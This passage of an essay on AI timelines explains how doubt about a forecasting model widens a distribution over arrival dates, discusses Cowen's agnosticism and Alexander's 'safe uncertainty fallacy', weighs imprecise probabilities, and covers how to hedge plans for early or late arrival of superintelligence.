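Even someone who accepts the November evidence may have little reason to narrow their forecast. Suppose Frida instead starts from Ord's March curve, which gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If the evidence is four times as likely in a world where the AI arrives in that period as in one where it doesn't, her 20% rises to 50%, and her median moves from 2038 to about 2031. But the evidence doesn't help her choose among the later dates, so their probabilities all fall by the same proportion. The date by which she is 90% confident the AI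 will have arrived is still roughly 60 years away.

To move that date much earlier, she would need evidence that no obstacle could delay AI by decades, but METR's search for bottlenecks covered only 12 months.

Recent forecasts also give a reason to be cautious about precision. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better methods and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised them. People whose model has just missed badly should probably widen their range of dates as well as shift it.

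### How doubt about a model changes a forecast

Forecasters can allow for the chance that their model is wrong with a method from the study of disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument in the report is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

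$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws are not rare. One analysis of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers would still go undetected.

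Ord and his co-authors split soundness into three parts, an adequate theory *T*, an adequate model *M* and correct calculations *C*:

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

In a timelines model, the theory might be that computing power and research effort drive progress. The model would be a set of equations describing that idea, with values for quantities like research taste. Someone who gives each part a 90% chance of being right should give the whole argument only 73%.

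To apply this to superintelligence, suppose Frida has two models and gives each equal weight. One extends recent trends and gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030. The other uses the base rate of ambitious technologies and gives 3%. Her overall probability is

$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 3\%=31.5\%$$

| Weight on the trend model | Chance of superintelligence by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 54% |
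| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 4% |

Doubting the trend model therefore doesn't bring the chance near zero. To get below 5%, Frida would have to be more than 96% sure that it is the wrong one to use. She also can't easily become confident of an early date, because a probability above 50% requires putting more than 82% of the weight on the trend model.

This calculation assumes that one of the two models is right and Frida doesn't know which. Another common way to combine forecasts, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 18%. The choice of method matters, but both answers are several times higher than the base-rate model's 3%.

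Ord and colleagues point out that doubt raises a very low probability estimate and lowers a very high one. Widening a whole distribution over arrival dates has a similar effect. In the table below, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by the factor in the heading.

| Median wait | Chance of an unexpected date | Spread of a factor of 2 | Spread of a factor of 4 |
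|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Arrival within 5 years | 0.5% | 10% |
| 3 years | No arrival within 20 years | 0.3% | 9% |

Humility therefore favours late dates only for people who started out confident in an early one. Someone whose median is three years away should take the late 2040s more seriously as they become humbler, while someone whose median is 30 years away should take the next five years much more seriously.

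### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Many people have argued that since nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, it won't arrive soon. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, calls the general move from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He replies that things sometimes happen soon even when nobody has any idea when they will happen.

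Alexander was responding to *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) about the danger that AI might destroy humanity. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He points out that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press when it was new. He also suspects that long chains of argument about AI tend to end in predictions of disaster because destruction is easier to describe than success.

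Alexander can't tell exactly how Cowen's argument is supposed to show that the risk is small, so he tests three readings of it, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. If the argument is that inventions have never killed everyone, it relies on a base rate whose choice Cowen doesn't defend. If it is that destruction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by thinking up more outcomes. If it is that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it, then by the same rule people early in 2020 shouldn't have worried about catching the coronavirus from each other.

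Cowen is right that detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* are unlikely. But "superintelligence by 2035" covers every scenario that gets there in time, so it can be much more likely than any one of them. For example, sixty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 0.5% chance each add up to 30%.

Cowen also doesn't advise people in his essay to expect a quiet future. He thinks the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, probably soon, so staying as we are isn't an option. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argues that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. These are mainly arguments about danger and policy, and someone could accept them all and still expect superintelligence in 2028.

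Alexander's own advice is that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This also becomes inconsistent when applied to dates, because superintelligence can't have a 50% chance of first arriving in each of the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s. To get a timeline, even a forecaster with no information has to choose a way of dividing up the future, as the waiting-time formulas do.

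### Refusing to give a number

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, no precise probability is justified. They would describe Frida's belief as a range, perhaps from 3% to 60%, and deny that 31.5% is more justified than the other values in that range. With single numbers, she might give 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim she knows nothing about, whereas a range would distinguish the two.

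A range can leave her unable to make a decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if superintelligence arrives by 2030. That is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. At 31.5% the government should spend the money, but the range includes probabilities on both sides of 10%, so it doesn't settle the question. If the government added a rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the range, it would act as if the chance were 60%. The same rule would lead it to overspend on many dangers that never materialised.

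In 2010 Elga argued that ranges can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers Frida two bets, one after the other. The first pays $12 if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and costs her $10 if it doesn't. The second pays $12 if it doesn't arrive by then and costs her $10 if it does. Taking both earns her $2 whatever happens. But the first is a bad bet if the probability of arrival by 2030 is 3%, and the second is a bad bet if it is 60%, so with her range she can refuse both. A defender of ranges can answer that she should consider the two bets together. That works when she knows the second bet is coming, but people making real decisions often don't know what they will be offered next.

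A range can still help determine whether more evidence would settle a decision. Suppose Frida learns something that is four times as likely if superintelligence arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. Her range moves to 11–86%, which is entirely above 10%, so the government should pay.

People who avoid stating rough probabilities usually still use them without admitting it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. Waiting was as much a choice as launching, and when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with whatever imprecise and contested estimates they can get.

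Ord's position is easy to confuse with this one, because he thinks the best short answer to when transformative AI will arrive is "we don't know". But he means that the distribution is wide, and he still gives its median and 80% interval, so readers can compare his forecast with others and score it later.

### How the next few years will test the forecasts

Suppose a narrow forecast gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and a broad one gives it 5%. That gap is close to the real one between the AI Futures Project, which gives 35–65% before 2028, and Ord, whose March interval implies a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029.

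If superintelligence arrives in 2027, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 5, which multiplies the odds on the narrow forecast by 10. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95 to 50, which multiplies the odds on the broad forecast by only 1.9. Someone who trusted the two forecasts equally beforehand would end up 91% confident in the narrow one in the first case and 66% confident in the broad one in the second.

The narrow forecaster said in advance that superintelligence was as likely as not to arrive in 2027, so its absence that year can't count heavily against them. The difference therefore isn't a bias in favour of bold forecasts. The narrow forecaster would lose much more if they repeated the forecast each year. If they give each new year a 50% chance and the broad forecaster gives it 5%, four years without superintelligence favour the broad forecaster by a factor of 13.

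Ord expects many people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without incident, since so many have heard of *AI 2027*. A ratio of 1.9 would be reason to judge the people who now say 2027 by the probabilities they gave, including those for later years, but not to dismiss the subject.

A serious pause in 2027 would prevent this test of the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes there won't be one. The test could also be spoiled by disagreement about whether superintelligence has arrived, especially if an AI is brilliant at research but has never run anything. Ord thinks such a system might resemble an extraordinarily bright graduate applying for entry-level jobs, and could need anything from six months to 20 years before it can do senior jobs.

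Narrower questions could provide evidence sooner. If AI is about to replace researchers, its progress on tasks that are hard to check should soon catch up with its progress on programming, and other leading companies should see accelerations like Anthropic's. If neither happens by the middle of 2027, that will be some evidence for a long delay after the automation of coding.

### Planning for early and late arrival

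Ord warns that a wide range of credible dates doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient one. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the experts think it may not erupt. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because by the time the date of transformative AI is clear, there will only be time for hasty measures.

Ord recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because the world would be least prepared for it. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, but each hour of work does three times as much good if AI comes early. Early arrival then accounts for 43% of the work's expected good. Ord thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may do too much, and may have gone from hedging against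 early arrival to betting on it.

Slow projects lose less than people expect under a broad forecast. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to take it up. With a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In general, if *p* is the chance that AI arrives too soon, a slow project beats a quick one when its value is more than

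$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as large, assuming that it is worthless if late. At 20%, it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable. At 50% it needs to be twice as valuable, and at 90% ten times. Founding a research field or training students could easily pass the first two tests. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would find that it was still their best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

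For someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view, the same formula rules out most such projects, and the priority is to gain time. Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and then for an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe by 2027.

The world would also have changed by the time of a late arrival. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore suggests being more open to policies that have no chance today, and less willing to compromise to please whoever is in charge now. He also advises against statements that would discredit their authors if AI took another ten years to arrive.

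Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass uneventfully. Few individuals can meet both conditions alone. Ord suggests that people specialise, so that those who can achieve something now do so while others build institutions that will take a decade.
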